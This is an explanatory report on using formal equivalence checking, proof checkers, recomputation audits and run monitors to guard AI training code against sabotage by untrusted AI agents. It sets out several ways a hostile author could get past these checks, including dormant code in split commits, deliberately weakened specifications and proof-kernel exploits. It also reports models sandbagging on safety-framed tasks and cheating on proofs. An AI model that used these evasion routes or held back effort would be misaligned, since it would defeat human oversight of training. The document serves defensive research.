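The triple means that whenever the programs f and g start in states related by P, and both finish, their final states are related by Q. For ordinary equivalence, P is "the inputs are the same" and Q is "the outputs are the same". For noninterference, f and g are the same program and P lets the secret or irrelevant part of the input differ.

Felsing, Grebing and colleagues (2014), in *Automating Regression Verification*, give an example with two programs that add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The first, a(n), finds the sum up to n − 1 and then adds n. The second, b(n, s), carries a running total s. It calls b(n − 1, s + n) until n reaches 0, then returns the total. The relation that connects them is

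a(n) + s = b(n, s)

It holds at n = 0, because a(0) is 0 and b(0, s) is s. If it holds for n − 1 and every s, it also holds for n, because

b(n, s) = b(n − 1, s + n) = a(n − 1) + s + n = a(n) + s

Setting s = 0 shows that the two programs agree. The proof never uses the formula for the sum, n(n + 1)/2. In general, comparing two similar programs doesn't require a description of what either one computes, which makes it much easier than proving a single program correct.

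Felsing and colleagues' tool, Rêve, finds such relations automatically. It proved equivalence for 20 of 23 equivalent pairs of programs and showed that all nine non-equivalent pairs differed, taking under half a minute each time. But each pair had at most 53 lines in total, and the programs used only whole numbers and no arrays. A training step has far more data but simpler loops, so these results don't directly show whether the approach would succeed or fail on one.

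### Three ways to use the old version

In *Regression Verification*, Strichman and Godlin proposed checking each new version of a program against the previous one. The user lists pairs of expressions, one from each version, that should always have the same value, leaving out those the change is meant to affect. The checker treats any unchanged function as a black box, so a language model with billions of parameters can appear in the proof as a single unknown. However, a change inside a function also affects every function that calls it, so those callers can't be black boxes unless the checker first proves the changed function equivalent. The tool based on this proposal proved equivalence for eight of Felsing and colleagues' 23 equivalent program pairs.

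One intended change can also produce too many counterexamples for anyone to approve one by one, so Strichman and Godlin planned to let users describe the allowed differences with a formula.

Kawaguchi, Lahiri and Rebelo (2010), in *Conditional equivalence*, require two versions to agree only on some of the inputs, and their method can work out for itself which inputs those are. This suits bug fixes. Take the averaging error that Hugging Face corrected, with two micro-batches of m and n tokens whose average losses are p and q. The old loss is (p + q) / 2 and the corrected one is (m · p + n · q) / (m + n). Subtracting the old from the new gives

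(m − n) · (p − q) / (2 · (m + n))

This is zero exactly when the two micro-batches have the same number of tokens or the same average loss. A reviewer can see from the condition that the fix does nothing on such batches. If the author had slipped in another change that affected those batches, the condition would be narrower than expected. Applying the method to hostile code in this way is an inference, since Kawaguchi and colleagues were concerned with changes that accidentally break other software. They tried early versions of the method on medium-sized C programs.

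Differential assertion checking, the method of Lahiri and colleagues, compares two versions of a program only by whether they fail assertions. The new version has a differential error if some input makes it fail an assertion when the old version could have passed. In one of their examples, a program copies text up to a size limit. The old version reads the next character and then checks the limit, while the new one checks the limit first. Their tool proved that the new version reads no memory that the old one doesn't. It also found that the reverse is false, because when the limit is zero the old version reads a character that the new one doesn't.

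The tool verified bug fixes in seven small programs with loops, although a person had to supply an extra condition for one of them. In a second test, Lahiri and colleagues looked for uses of null pointers in 127 altered versions of seven C programs. Checking each version alone produced warnings for 110 versions, and most of the warnings were probably false alarms. Comparing each version with its predecessor reduced the number with warnings to 50. The tool checked only two passes through each loop in this test, so it could have missed errors.

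This method allows too much for a defence against sabotage. It accepts any change in behaviour that doesn't make an assertion fail, and it lets the new version do anything on inputs where the old version always fails.

More recent tools still leave many pairs undecided. *PASDA* (2023) describes one that correctly classified 61% to 74% of 141 program pairs as equivalent or not, with time limits from ten seconds to an hour. When the tool can't find a proof, it makes a best guess, which may help a developer but shouldn't count as a certificate.

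### A penalty added to the loss

Suppose the old program computes a loss ℓ from the parameters θ and a batch B. An AI agent submits a new version that adds a penalty z with weight w:

new loss = ℓ(θ, B) + w · z(θ)

Let z be the sum of the squares of the parameters, a common penalty that discourages large values. If the model has one parameter, θ = 3, and the old loss is 2, then z is 9. With w = 0.01, the new loss is 2 + 0.01 × 9 = 2.09.

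A specification for this change could have three parts. Each assumes that both programs start with the same parameters, batch, optimizer state and random seed.

1. If w = 0, the new program does exactly what the old one did.
2. For every w, the new loss minus the old loss is w · z(θ), where z(θ) = θ₁² + θ₂² + … over all the parameters.
3. The change leaves the data order, the optimizer and the logging alone.

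For part 2, the checker first confirms that both programs call the same model code with the same inputs, so it can write ℓ for the result in both. It then asks a solver for values with

(ℓ + w · z) − ℓ ≠ w · z

There are none, because ℓ cancels.

For part 1, setting w = 0 turns the new loss into ℓ. The gradients must match too. If the old gradient for a parameter θ is g, the new one is g + 2 · w · θ, which equals g when w = 0. Both programs therefore make the same update and start the next step with the same parameters. The same argument applies to every later step in the run.

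With any other w, part 2 holds only while the two programs have the same parameters. For example, if θ = 3, g = 0.5, w = 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1, the simple update rule changes θ to 3 − 0.1 · 0.5 = 2.95 in the old program. In the new program, the gradient is 0.5 + 2 · 0.01 · 3 = 0.56, so θ becomes 3 − 0.1 · 0.56 = 2.944. At the next step, the losses differ both because of the penalty and because the parameters differ. A proof can show exactly what the change does to one step, but it gives no simple formula for how the finished models will differ.

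Part 3 also needs careful wording. The optimizer receives a different gradient, so it returns different parameters even if nobody touched its code. What the checker has to prove is that the optimizer is the same function as before:

for all θ, g, s: new_optimizer(θ, g, s) = old_optimizer(θ, g, s)

where s is the optimizer's stored state. If the code and everything it calls are identical, this is immediate. The same goes for logging, though the specification should also state whether the log records ℓ or the total. For the data order, the checker proves noninterference, so that neither w nor z can affect which documents come next. This could fail by accident. If the penalty used random numbers from the same generator as the data loader, every later shuffle would change, even with w = 0.

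All three parts are necessary. A hostile author could write a program that behaves correctly when w = 0 and ignores some of each batch otherwise. It would satisfy part 1 but fail part 2, because the difference in loss would no longer be w · z.

Rounding also causes some problems here. If a parameter reached 10²⁰, its square would be too large for the 32-bit format and the computer would store it as infinity. Zero times infinity is "not a number", so with w = 0 the new program would fail while the old one kept running. The code can avoid this by skipping the penalty when w = 0. Part 2 is true only in exact arithmetic, because the computer rounds the sum of ℓ and w · z.

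The specification has to include the formula for z. If z were whatever the author's code computed, any new loss would satisfy part 2, because the author could set w to 1 and define z as the new loss minus the old one.

A reviewer still has to judge whether the intended changes are wise. In one commit that Bhatia and colleagues describe, a developer changed the weight of a penalty from 0.00001 to 0.00000001. A checker could prove that this makes the penalty a thousand times weaker and changes nothing else. Someone who understands the training run would still have to decide whether the model needed the stronger penalty, because a harmful change would also pass the check.

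Other intended changes divide in a similar way:

| Change | What a proof can show | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| New optimizer | The update follows the published formula, and the loss and gradient are as before | Whether it suits this model |
| New dataset | The loader treats the new files exactly as it treated the old ones | What the documents contain |
| Filter threshold moved from 0.5 to 0.6 | Only documents that score between the two are affected | Whether those documents belong in the training data |

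### Splitting a commit

Suppose an agent submits a commit that rewrites 2,000 lines of a training loop and also adds the penalty. Someone can split the commit into two steps. The first step does the rewriting, and a checker proves that the resulting program behaves the same as the original. The second step adds the penalty in perhaps ten lines, which a person reads. Anthropic reports that human review is its bottleneck, so this could save a lot of time there.

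Felsing and colleagues used an intermediate program to prove a hard case, though both of their steps preserved behaviour. The original program counts a number's digits by repeatedly dividing it by 10. A faster version compares the number with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 and divides only once for every four digits. Rêve couldn't prove the two equivalent directly. The handwritten intermediate program repeats the original loop's body four times per pass, and Rêve proved it equivalent to the faster version in 11.3 seconds.

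Tools can also do part of the separation. *Difference Verification with Conditions* (2020) describes a method that compares two versions of a program and then has a verifier check only the behaviour that the change affects.

An untrusted AI agent can do the splitting, because the proof fails if the agent puts a change of behaviour into the part meant to preserve behaviour.

The weak point is the assumption that a short change has a small effect. A hostile author could use the long part to prepare for the short one. For example, the rewritten code might contain a section that does nothing while some setting is off. The checker would correctly report that the rewritten program is equivalent to the original with the setting off. The short part could then switch the setting on, and the reviewer would see one harmless-looking line.

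It is better to make the short change first, in the old code that people already know. The reviewer reads the ten lines there, and the checker proves that the rewritten program matches the old program with those ten lines added, so the reviewer never has to understand the rewritten code. The proof should cover every setting the team might use, and the next change should start again from the readable version, so that dormant code in the rewritten version can't become active later. The team would have to maintain a simple version alongside the fast one, as engineers already do with PyTorch references for kernels. This whole argument about hostile splits is an inference, since these verification methods were built for honest developers.

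### Who writes the specification

The specification for the penalty is short enough for a person to write, but in practice an AI agent will often write the code, the specification and the proof together. A successful proof may then mean very little.

A weak specification might require only that the new loss is never smaller than the old one. The penalty satisfies this if w isn't negative, but so does a program that doubles every positive loss. An empty specification is worse because every program satisfies it. For example, it might apply only when w is both above and below zero, which never happens. A proof checker would accept proofs for both specifications, because it checks the reasoning in a proof, not whether the specification matches what anyone wanted.

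Most measurements of AI-written proofs don't test whether a model can decide what to prove. Amrollahi and colleagues tested models on the Lean benchmarks Verina and VeriBench and gave them the specification with each task, so the low success rates only measure how well the models wrote code and proofs.

Verina can also test the specifications that models write. In 2025, Verina reported that the best model tested wrote a specification that accepts correct results and rejects wrong ones for only about half of the tasks. A third Lean benchmark, CLEVER, is stricter. Amrollahi and colleagues note that it requires the model's specification to match a reference specification, so a proof of something weaker doesn't count. The models tested on it in 2025 almost never completed a whole task. Current models would surely do much better on both benchmarks, but the scores describe models that were trying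 to write good specifications, so they don't indicate how often a reviewer would notice one that a model had weakened on purpose.

Several checks can expose a weak specification, whoever wrote it:

- **Is there any input it applies to?** A solver can look for one. If none exists, the specification is empty.
- **Does it allow two different results for the same input?** With "the new loss is never smaller", an old loss of 2 allows both 3 and 5. The exact formula with w · z allows only one.
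- **Does it reject programs that someone has broken on purpose?** Changing w · z to 2 · w · z should make the proof fail. The developers of LARK tested their kernel checker this way.
- **Does it match a specification that someone else wrote from the same request?** CLEVER works this way, but real changes come without a reference, so a second person or model would have to write one.

The first three checks would all pass a specification that is precise but wrong, such as ℓ − w · z, which rewards large parameters instead of penalizing them. Only the last check, or a person who reads the formula, could catch this error. So if the author may be hostile, someone who hasn't seen the first specification should write the second.

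Optimists can point out that relational specifications are short. Felsing and colleagues observe that the complexity of such a specification often depends on how much the two versions differ rather than on the programs' size. An agent could write thousands of lines of code and proof, and a person would read only the few lines that define the intended difference. Theorem's customer did something similar with its new parser.

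Strichman and Godlin are more pessimistic about specifications that don't rely on an old version of the code. They argue that programmers in industry can't realistically write more than simple assertions, and that describing what code should do is often as hard as writing it. Some people who work on verification for AI security go further and say that, pure functions aside, most software has no usable specification.

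Both views are probably right about different parts of a training pipeline. A loss term or an optimizer usually starts as a formula in a paper, so most of its specification exists before anyone writes the code. Agents also write the scripts that launch jobs, retry failed machines and choose which checkpoint to resume from. These scripts have no such formula, and a proof about the loss doesn't cover them.

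## What a certificate depends on

Suppose an AI agent rewrites an attention kernel and the code that splits attention across GPUs, and a checker issues a certificate for the change. The certificate covers two formulas that the checker built and compared. It is evidence about the model the company will train only if several other things, together called the trusted base, also work correctly.

| Step | What has to be true |
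|---|---|
| Reference program | It computes what the team wants |
| Extraction | The graph or trace describes what the new code does |
| Operation models | The checker's formula for each operation matches the real operation |
| Solver or proof checker | Its verdict is correct |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the checked code does |
| Hardware | The chips carry out the machine code correctly |
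| Launch | The run uses the files that the checker saw |

The author of a change shouldn't control the reference program, because equivalent code will share any harmful behaviour in the reference. In Plumbline, Wen and colleagues never take a reference from the code they are testing. They use, for example, the model's official release or a separate recomputation. They acknowledge that this can still miss bugs in the official code, because some frameworks run that code themselves and the same bug then appears on both sides of the comparison.

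### Who supplies the graph

A checker for Python training code rarely works on the source text directly. It needs a list of the operations the code performs, which somebody has to produce.

In Dirigo, Biberstein and colleagues run the program with hooks in PyTorch and in the software that launches GPU kernels, and log every call along with the code of each kernel. They run the program several times on different tensors and check that the log stays the same. They ignore side effects, which are anything a program does besides computing its output tensors, such as writing a file.

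Logging a run works well for benign code, which performs the same operations every time. But the logger runs in the same process as the program, so hostile code could in principle detect it and behave differently, or interfere with the log. Repeating the run helps little against rare deviations. If a program misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, ten logged runs will all look normal 99% of the time. If it misbehaves only after a certain date, earlier runs won't reveal it. These points about hostile code are inferences, since Biberstein and colleagues were looking for accidental bugs.

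TrainVerify gets both of its graphs from nnScaler and doesn't monitor the distributed program as it runs. Lu and colleagues also use nnScaler's metadata to work out how the plan splits each tensor. Tensors in the two graphs can have different labels, so TrainVerify matches operations by the line of source code they came from.

If the agent has changed only the model, this evidence comes from software that the agent didn't write. If it has changed nnScaler, the evidence comes from the code being checked, and a proof could be valid even though the graph it relies on is false. The same certificate therefore gives less assurance about a change to nnScaler than about a change to the model.

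Independent extraction would need at least three things. The extractor should read the exact file that will run, as LARK does when it translates a kernel into Lean, instead of relying on an observed run of the program. It should reject anything it can't model, including calls that read files or the clock. And someone other than the code's author should control the extractor, its settings and the machine it runs on.

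Another solution is to train from the extracted graph. Biberstein and colleagues note that JAX already records a function once and reuses the recording for every input of the same shape. If the checker receives that recording and the training run executes it, hostile code gains nothing by behaving well while JAX records it, because the original Python never runs again. If the hostile code behaves badly during the recording, the checker receives the bad version. This is also an inference, and it covers only what is in the graph. The data loader and the scripts that start the run would still need their own checks.

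### Formulas for each operation

The checker also needs a formula, usually written by hand, for each operation in the graph. Dirigo has to undo a change made by NVIDIA's compiler, which replaces functions such as tanh with approximations made of simpler steps. Biberstein and colleagues wrote eleven patterns that match these steps and turn them back into the original function. If a pattern were too loose, Dirigo could treat slightly different code as tanh and accept it.

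The formulas rarely change and many certificates use them, so it makes sense to test them heavily against the real operations. The real operations can be wrong too. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) describes a tool that generates unusual test programs. The tool found 128 new bugs across many systems, some of them in PyTorch.

### What a solver's answer is worth

If a solver finds an input on which two programs differ, running both programs on that input can confirm the difference, but running them can't confirm a solver's result that no such input exists. Dirigo and TrainVerify both use the solver Z3 and rely on that result without checking it independently, so a wrong "no difference" from Z3 would produce a false certificate.

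*Once4All* (2025) reports 43 confirmed bugs in the solvers Z3 and cvc5. Most of them only made the solver crash, which would delay a check but wouldn't cause any code to be approved. Four were soundness bugs, in which the solver gave a wrong answer. Three of the bugs in Z3 had been there for over six years. In October 2026, *Typed Template Fuzzing* reported 37 more confirmed bugs in the same two solvers, found in a six-month search.

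One of those was a soundness bug in Z3, which wrongly reported a solution to a formula that mixed whole numbers with a cosine. In an equivalence check, this error would be a false alarm, and replaying the supposed counterexample would expose it. The dangerous error is missing a real solution, because the check would then certify programs that differ. The published counts don't separate the two kinds of error. *ELFuzz* (2025) also found five flaws in cvc5 that attackers might be able to exploit, so a company should run its solver in isolation when the formulas come from untrusted code.

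A solver can avoid asking for trust by giving a proof along with its answer. Suppose it claims that no numbers satisfy all three of these conditions:

x ≥ y + 1

y ≥ z

z ≥ x

The proof is an instruction to add the three inequalities, which gives x + y + z ≥ x + y + z + 1, or 0 ≥ 1, which is impossible. When there are thousands of inequalities, finding the right ones to add can take a long search, but a short program can add them and confirm the contradiction. A certificate that passes this check is valid even if the solver that produced it is buggy or hostile.

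The short program still has to be correct, and so does the software that turned the two programs into a formula.

### Proof checkers facing a hostile author

In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, a small part called the kernel (unrelated to GPU kernels) checks every step of a proof, while the rest of the system helps people and AI agents write proofs. In January 2026, several verification researchers argued that checking by a kernel isn't enough when an AI writes the proof, because proof assistants are not robust against adversaries.

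They gave three main reasons. An AI could add an assumption that makes the theorem easy to prove but that the user would not accept. Lean also lets a proof file run its own code while Lean processes it, which is convenient for mathematicians but lets a hostile author tamper with the system. Finally, kernels have bugs that let them accept a proof of a false statement. Any claim follows from a contradiction, so one such bug could let an AI "prove" any two programs equivalent. The bug tracker for Agda, another proof assistant, had 83 reports of such proofs, nine of them still open. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, Jones (2026) singled out a related problem, in which a language model rewrites a question into an easier one and proves that instead.

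One commenter replied that proof assistants are still much closer to being secure than other software, and that their weaknesses come from a lack of effort rather than any basic difficulty. The commenter added that Lean's kernel had no known holes. Another reply mentioned Comparator, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors.

In the tool described in Reservoir's *Comparator*, the user writes a challenge file that states the claim, and the author submits a solution. Comparator runs the author's code only inside a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach on the computer. It then converts the finished proof into a plain data file, which can't run anything, and checks that file. A second kernel called nanoda, written separately, is optional. According to a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, the challenge file has to be trustworthy in all circumstances, so letting an AI generate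 it would defeat the purpose. Reservoir also lists SafeVerify, which checks a submission against a given statement, and lean4checker, which runs a compiled proof through the kernel again.

Lean's guidance now separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from possibly malicious ones, which need stronger checks. A kernel bug fixed on 22 July 2026 shows why (Lean, 2026). Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Hostile code could use the bug to get a false theorem accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, which Comparator prevents.

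The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a false "disproof", written with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The kernel accepted it because it mishandled one kind of definition. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix within an hour, according to their account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

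This bug got past Comparator. Nanoda didn't have it, but Lean (2026) reports that Kumar wrote a single proof that exploited both the bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda. The notes for Lean's next version, 4.33.0, confirm that some kernel bugs affect Comparator unless an external checker also runs.

A second checker is still worth having, because a hostile author then needs two unfixed bugs instead of one, and more checkers would raise the number further. For accidental errors, the miss rates of independent checkers multiply, so if two such checkers each missed one error in 1,000, both would miss only one in a million. Kumar's double exploit shows that this multiplication fails for a hostile author, who can look for one bug in each checker and exploit both in the same proof.

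Errors outside the kernel can also let an invalid proof pass. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed Lean marking an obviously bogus proof as checked. The kernel was sound, but a function for extracting substrings was faulty.

In April, someone tested a compression program that Claude had helped to prove correct in Lean. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the result that 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the program's own code, and that both bugs found were outside what the proofs covered. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* (2026) explains that one was a memory error in the software that every compiled Lean program relies on. The other was in the part of the program that reads archive files, where a malformed file could make the program fail.

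How much these bugs matter depends partly on whether people would notice an exploit. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists bet $256 on whether they would. Max, who works on formal methods and security, predicts that within a year a flawed AI-written proof of an important result will pass Comparator and fool experienced Lean users for at least 48 hours. His main reason is that AI models in training learn to cheat on whatever test they face. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean extensions, also expects more bugs and more cheating but thinks experts would spot the exploit sooner. Lean offers many ways to inspect a proof, and an exploit that gets past the kernel tends to look odd in some other view. For example, writing out the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

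Thomas's argument is weaker for training code. A claimed solution to a famous problem attracts experts, but nobody will spend two days inspecting the proof of each new kernel. A company could automate some inspections and reject any proof file that runs its own code, since a proof about a kernel has little need to do that.

### Compilers and chips

Dirigo and LARK check kernels in PTX, which NVIDIA's software then translates into the instructions the GPU executes. The certificate doesn't cover that translation, or anything that happens to the code afterwards.

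Compilers can introduce errors by accident. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traced 8% of 88 silent training errors to compilers and 12% to hardware. In one case, PyTorch's compiler reused old compiled code when it should have recompiled. After a developer ran a step that only made predictions, the model stopped updating, even though the Python code was correct. A hostile author could also look for correct code that a known compiler bug would break, though this is an inference.

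Ken Thompson described a hostile compiler in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It added a backdoor when it compiled the program that checks passwords. When it compiled its own source code, it inserted the code for both tricks into the new copy. The author could then delete the tricks from the source code, and they would survive in the compiled compiler, where nobody could find them by reading source code.

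David Wheeler published an answer in 2005 and developed it further in his 2009 dissertation. He called it diverse double-compiling. Call the suspect compiler A, and suppose that it came from compiling its own source code with itself. The test needs a second compiler, T, from an independent source:

1. Compile A's source code with T. The result is a new compiler, X.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with X. The result is Y.
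3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

X and an honest A contain different instructions because different compilers produced them. But they come from the same source code, so they should turn the same input into the same output. Y should therefore be identical to A. If A contains a hidden trick that isn't in its source code, Y will lack it and the comparison will fail. T can be slow and produce poor code, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick. The test shows only that A matches its source code, so someone still has to read the source.

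Outsiders can't apply this to the last stage of NVIDIA's compiler, because NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code. They can check the compiler's output instead, at least for some properties. For example, Yang and colleagues' tool for comparing orders of addition already reads fully compiled kernels.

The chips are the only layer below the compiler, and they sometimes return a wrong result without warning. No proof about software can rule this out. Rerunning part of the computation on different machines can reveal these errors, provided that correct machines would produce identical bits.

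### Tying the certificate to the run

A certificate gives no protection if the company trains with code other than the code that was checked. The usual safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash under a modern method. The certificate should list the hashes of the reference program, the new code, the settings, the compiled files and the checker. A launcher that the agent can't edit compares these with the hashes of the files on each machine and blocks the training run if any differ.

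The list has to include libraries. Wen and colleagues point out that a library older than the framework expects can change results without causing an error. They also cite a study of deep-learning software in which half the bugs of this type appeared in a different component from the one that introduced them. One of Plumbline's checks confirms that a job runs the intended framework version with the library versions that the framework declares.

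A hash of a compiled file doesn't show which source code it came from, but a reproducible build lets people check. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible for trivial reasons, such as storing the time of compilation in the file. Once a team has removed these differences, two groups can compile the code on separate machines and compare hashes. If a saboteur replaced the compiled file on one machine, the hashes would differ. If both groups used the same compromised compiler, though, they would get the same sabotaged file, so diverse double-compiling is still useful.

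### Recomputing part of the run

Hashes show what the machines had when the run began, but not what they did afterwards. Auditors can check the training itself by repeating some of it. The company saves the full training state at intervals and publishes a hash of each saved state. After the run, the auditors pick some intervals at random, rerun the training from the saved state at the start of each, and check whether the hash of the result matches the next published hash.

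Saving every step would take too much storage. With 32-bit numbers, the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model and Adam's two running averages take about 4.9 terabytes for each step. Suppose instead that the company divides a run of 100,000 steps into 100 segments of 1,000, and the auditors repeat five of them, using 5% of the run's compute. The auditors have about a 68% chance of finding out if someone tampered with 20 of the segments, but only a 5% chance if someone tampered with one.

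The comparison needs bit-identical execution, because otherwise the hashes would never match. It also needs independent machines and a separately built copy of the software. The auditors have to run the certified code, because no single GPU could run the simple reference program at this size. They check that the cluster executed the certified code faithfully, and rely on the proof to show that the code is correct.

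Verde, published by Gensyn researchers in 2025, compares two full training runs instead of using random sampling. Two parties train the same model, and each records a hash of its state after every step. If the final hashes match, a referee accepts the result. Otherwise, the referee uses binary search to find a step that the parties started in the same state and finished in different ones. For 100,000 steps, this takes at most 17 comparisons. The referee then narrows the dispute to a single operation within that step and recomputes only that operation.

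The referee does almost no computation, and the result is right if at least one of the two parties is honest. But somebody has to pay for training twice, which few companies would do for a frontier model, though they could use the method on selected segments of training. The method also can't find sabotage in the training program itself, because two honest parties would run the same harmful code and get the same result.

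### Records of training

Other researchers have tried to make a training record convincing by itself. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, by Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), reviews these methods, which aim to settle who owns a model. The owner shows the data, the training code and a series of saved models M₁, M₂ and so on, each of which should follow from the one before:

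Mᵢ₊₁ = Mᵢ + update(Mᵢ, Dᵢ) + zᵢ

Dᵢ is the data used between the two saved models, and zᵢ is a small difference that the verifier tolerates because of random noise in the hardware. Someone who stole the finished model would have to invent the whole series.

Some methods check a series of saved models by retraining parts of it, but researchers have forged records that pass. Other methods look only at statistics of the saved models, and Chang and colleagues broke one of these by slightly changing a known attack. They propose a replacement in which the verifier constructs artificial data that would lead to the same series, then tests how well new models learn from it. New models tend to learn poorly from data constructed from forged records. The method withstood the attacks that had broken the others, but it picks the best of several rival claims, and a company checking its own run has only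 one claim.

These methods also address a different threat, a thief who has to invent a training run that never happened. A saboteur inside a company changes a real run, and an accurate record of that run would pass because each saved model follows from the last. This suggests, though only by inference, that a record is useful against sabotage mainly when someone recomputes the run with code they trust.

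### Monitoring the run

During training, a monitor can check some of what the proofs leave out. In 2022, Hugging Face was training BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on 384 GPUs. Some small layers were supposed to stay identical on several GPUs, but a bug in the optimizer limited the size of their gradients on only the first GPU, so the copies drifted apart. The loss looked normal, so the developers didn't notice for ten days. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the copies after 4,000 steps changed the loss on test data by 4.7%.

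TrainCheck is a tool that looks for violations of training invariants, which are rules that should hold throughout a run. For BLOOM, the rule is that weights meant to be copies of each other stay equal. TrainCheck learns such rules automatically by running sample programs known to work, recording their function calls and the state of the model, and proposing rules that fit the recordings. It also works out when each rule applies, because most weights in a split model are supposed to differ between GPUs.

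Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step. Methods that monitor the loss, accuracy and size of the gradients detected only two. TrainCheck also found six unknown bugs in widely used libraries. When it learned its rules from five or six sample programs, fewer than 2% of the rules raised false alarms. It usually slowed training by less than 2%, though it slowed small programs by up to 63%.

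TrainCheck monitors the actual run, so it can catch errors in places that TrainVerify leaves out, such as an optimizer that updates only some of the parameters. It doesn't need a reference program either. But its rules are much weaker than equivalence. For example, a rule that all copies must match would not catch a gradient that is slightly wrong in the same way on every GPU. TrainCheck also can't monitor what happens inside GPU kernels, and it records events from within the Python program, so hostile code could interfere with it as it could with Dirigo's log. If it inferred its rules from sabotaged sample runs, those rules could accept the sabotage as normal behaviour. The points about hostile code are inferences.

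One of the two errors that TrainCheck missed was in the code that saves the model, which TrainCheck doesn't examine closely. Plumbline tests this code with exact comparisons. After a run resumes, it compares every GPU's state bit for bit with the state at the moment of saving. To test the code that exports a finished model, it trains for one step with the learning rate set to zero. This step shouldn't change the weights, so the exported weights have to match the originals exactly.

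## Sabotage that equivalence checking would miss

A saboteur who can't get a wrong program past the checker can look for harm that the checker doesn't test for. Suppose a program prints a class's average mark and lists the students from highest mark to lowest. An AI agent rewrites it to run faster, and a checker compares the new version with the old one.

| Where the harm is | In the class program | Result of the check | What else could find it |
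|---|---|---|---|
| In behaviour that the checker models | The average leaves out one student | Caught | Tests, if they happen to cover it |
| In something the model ignores | The output is right but takes an hour | Missed | Measuring time, memory and other effects |
| Inside an allowed approximation | The average may be off by 0.1, and it is always 0.1 too high | Missed | Looking for a steady bias over many results |
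| In a choice the specification leaves open | Students with equal marks may come in any order, and the same one always comes first | Missed | A stricter specification |
| In the reference program already | Both versions count absent students as zero | Missed | A specification from another source |
| In the checker or toolchain | A bug makes the checker skip the list | Missed | A second, independent checker |
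| In useful work left undone | The agent could have doubled the speed but gained 5% | Missed | Giving someone else the same task |

Which row a change belongs in depends on the check as well as the change. The 600 faulty kernels that Dirigo found belong in the first row. A weight that never changes because the program rounds it to bfloat16 belongs in the second row if the checker treats arithmetic as exact, but in the first if the specification includes rounding. A team can move some kinds of sabotage into the first row by modelling the program more accurately, though this usually makes the proofs harder.

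None of these improvements would catch work left undone. Every program is equivalent to itself, so an agent that changes nothing and reports that it found no way to speed up the code will pass. UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage in the models it tested, but all of them sometimes completed tasks only partly. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang et al., 2026) cites a more worrying result from OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks framed as safety research than otherwise matched tasks without that framing. Much of the difference remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and runs in which the model stated that it meant to hold back. Comparing matched tasks can reveal a pattern, but it can't show that any one piece of work is worse than it should be.

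### The world and the specification

A proof shows that code meets its specification, but it doesn't show that the specification matches the world. Suppose a specification requires a filter to keep only documents with a toxicity score below 0.5. A checker can catch code that also keeps a document scoring exactly 0.5, because that code breaks the specification. But if the scoring method gives low scores to harmful documents, the code can let them through and still meet the specification.

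In equivalence checking, the reference program is the specification, so errors in it belong to this second gap. The proof can be correct in five of the six cases in the table that the check misses, and fails only in the one about the checker and toolchain.

Compilers provide a well-known example. A careful program overwrites a password in memory after using it. The compiler detects that nothing reads the new value, so it removes the overwrite to save time. The program's output stays the same, but the password remains in memory. D'Silva, Payer and Song, in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, point out that researchers had formally proved this optimization correct. The proofs cover the state of the program but not that of the machine it runs on. Xu, Lu and colleagues, in *Silent Bugs Matter*, likewise conclude that correct compilers can introduce security bugs, because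 security involves more than equivalence.

Checking for such leaks separately is much harder than checking equivalence. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) showed that, for this same optimization, a program can verify correctness in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the code. But no program can always decide afterwards whether the optimization has introduced a new leak. They propose a cautious method that keeps some overwriting the compiler could safely have removed. D'Silva and colleagues suggest including more of the machine in the model. LARK's certificates for GPU kernels have a similar gap, since they don't rule out writes to memory outside the kernel's own tensors.

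### Where human and AI reviewers already do best

In April 2026, researchers reported that the best auditor of deliberately altered research code scored an AUROC of 0.77, and that harmful design choices were harder to locate than logic errors. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is here the chance that the auditor gives a randomly chosen altered project a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect auditor would score 1.

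One objection to the whole approach is that equivalence checking is strongest against errors of logic, which reviewers already find most easily. It does little against sabotage in design choices, such as which data to use or how long to train, because those choices usually have no reference program to compare against. A company could therefore spend a lot on proofs and strengthen the part of its defence that needed it least.

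Shenoy and colleagues' newer study suggests that sabotage in research projects is very hard to detect. A human researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly and produced 12 sabotaged versions, with the freedom to interfere at any stage from design to the final report. Human auditors had 90 minutes per project, help from AI models and a full log of the files and commands. Their AUROC was 0.59, not significantly better than guessing, and they fully identified 17% of the acts of sabotage they encountered. GPT-6 Astra, which could not run experiments, had the highest AUROC of the AI auditors, at 0.74. One person did all the sabotage, so the exact figures may not apply to other saboteurs.

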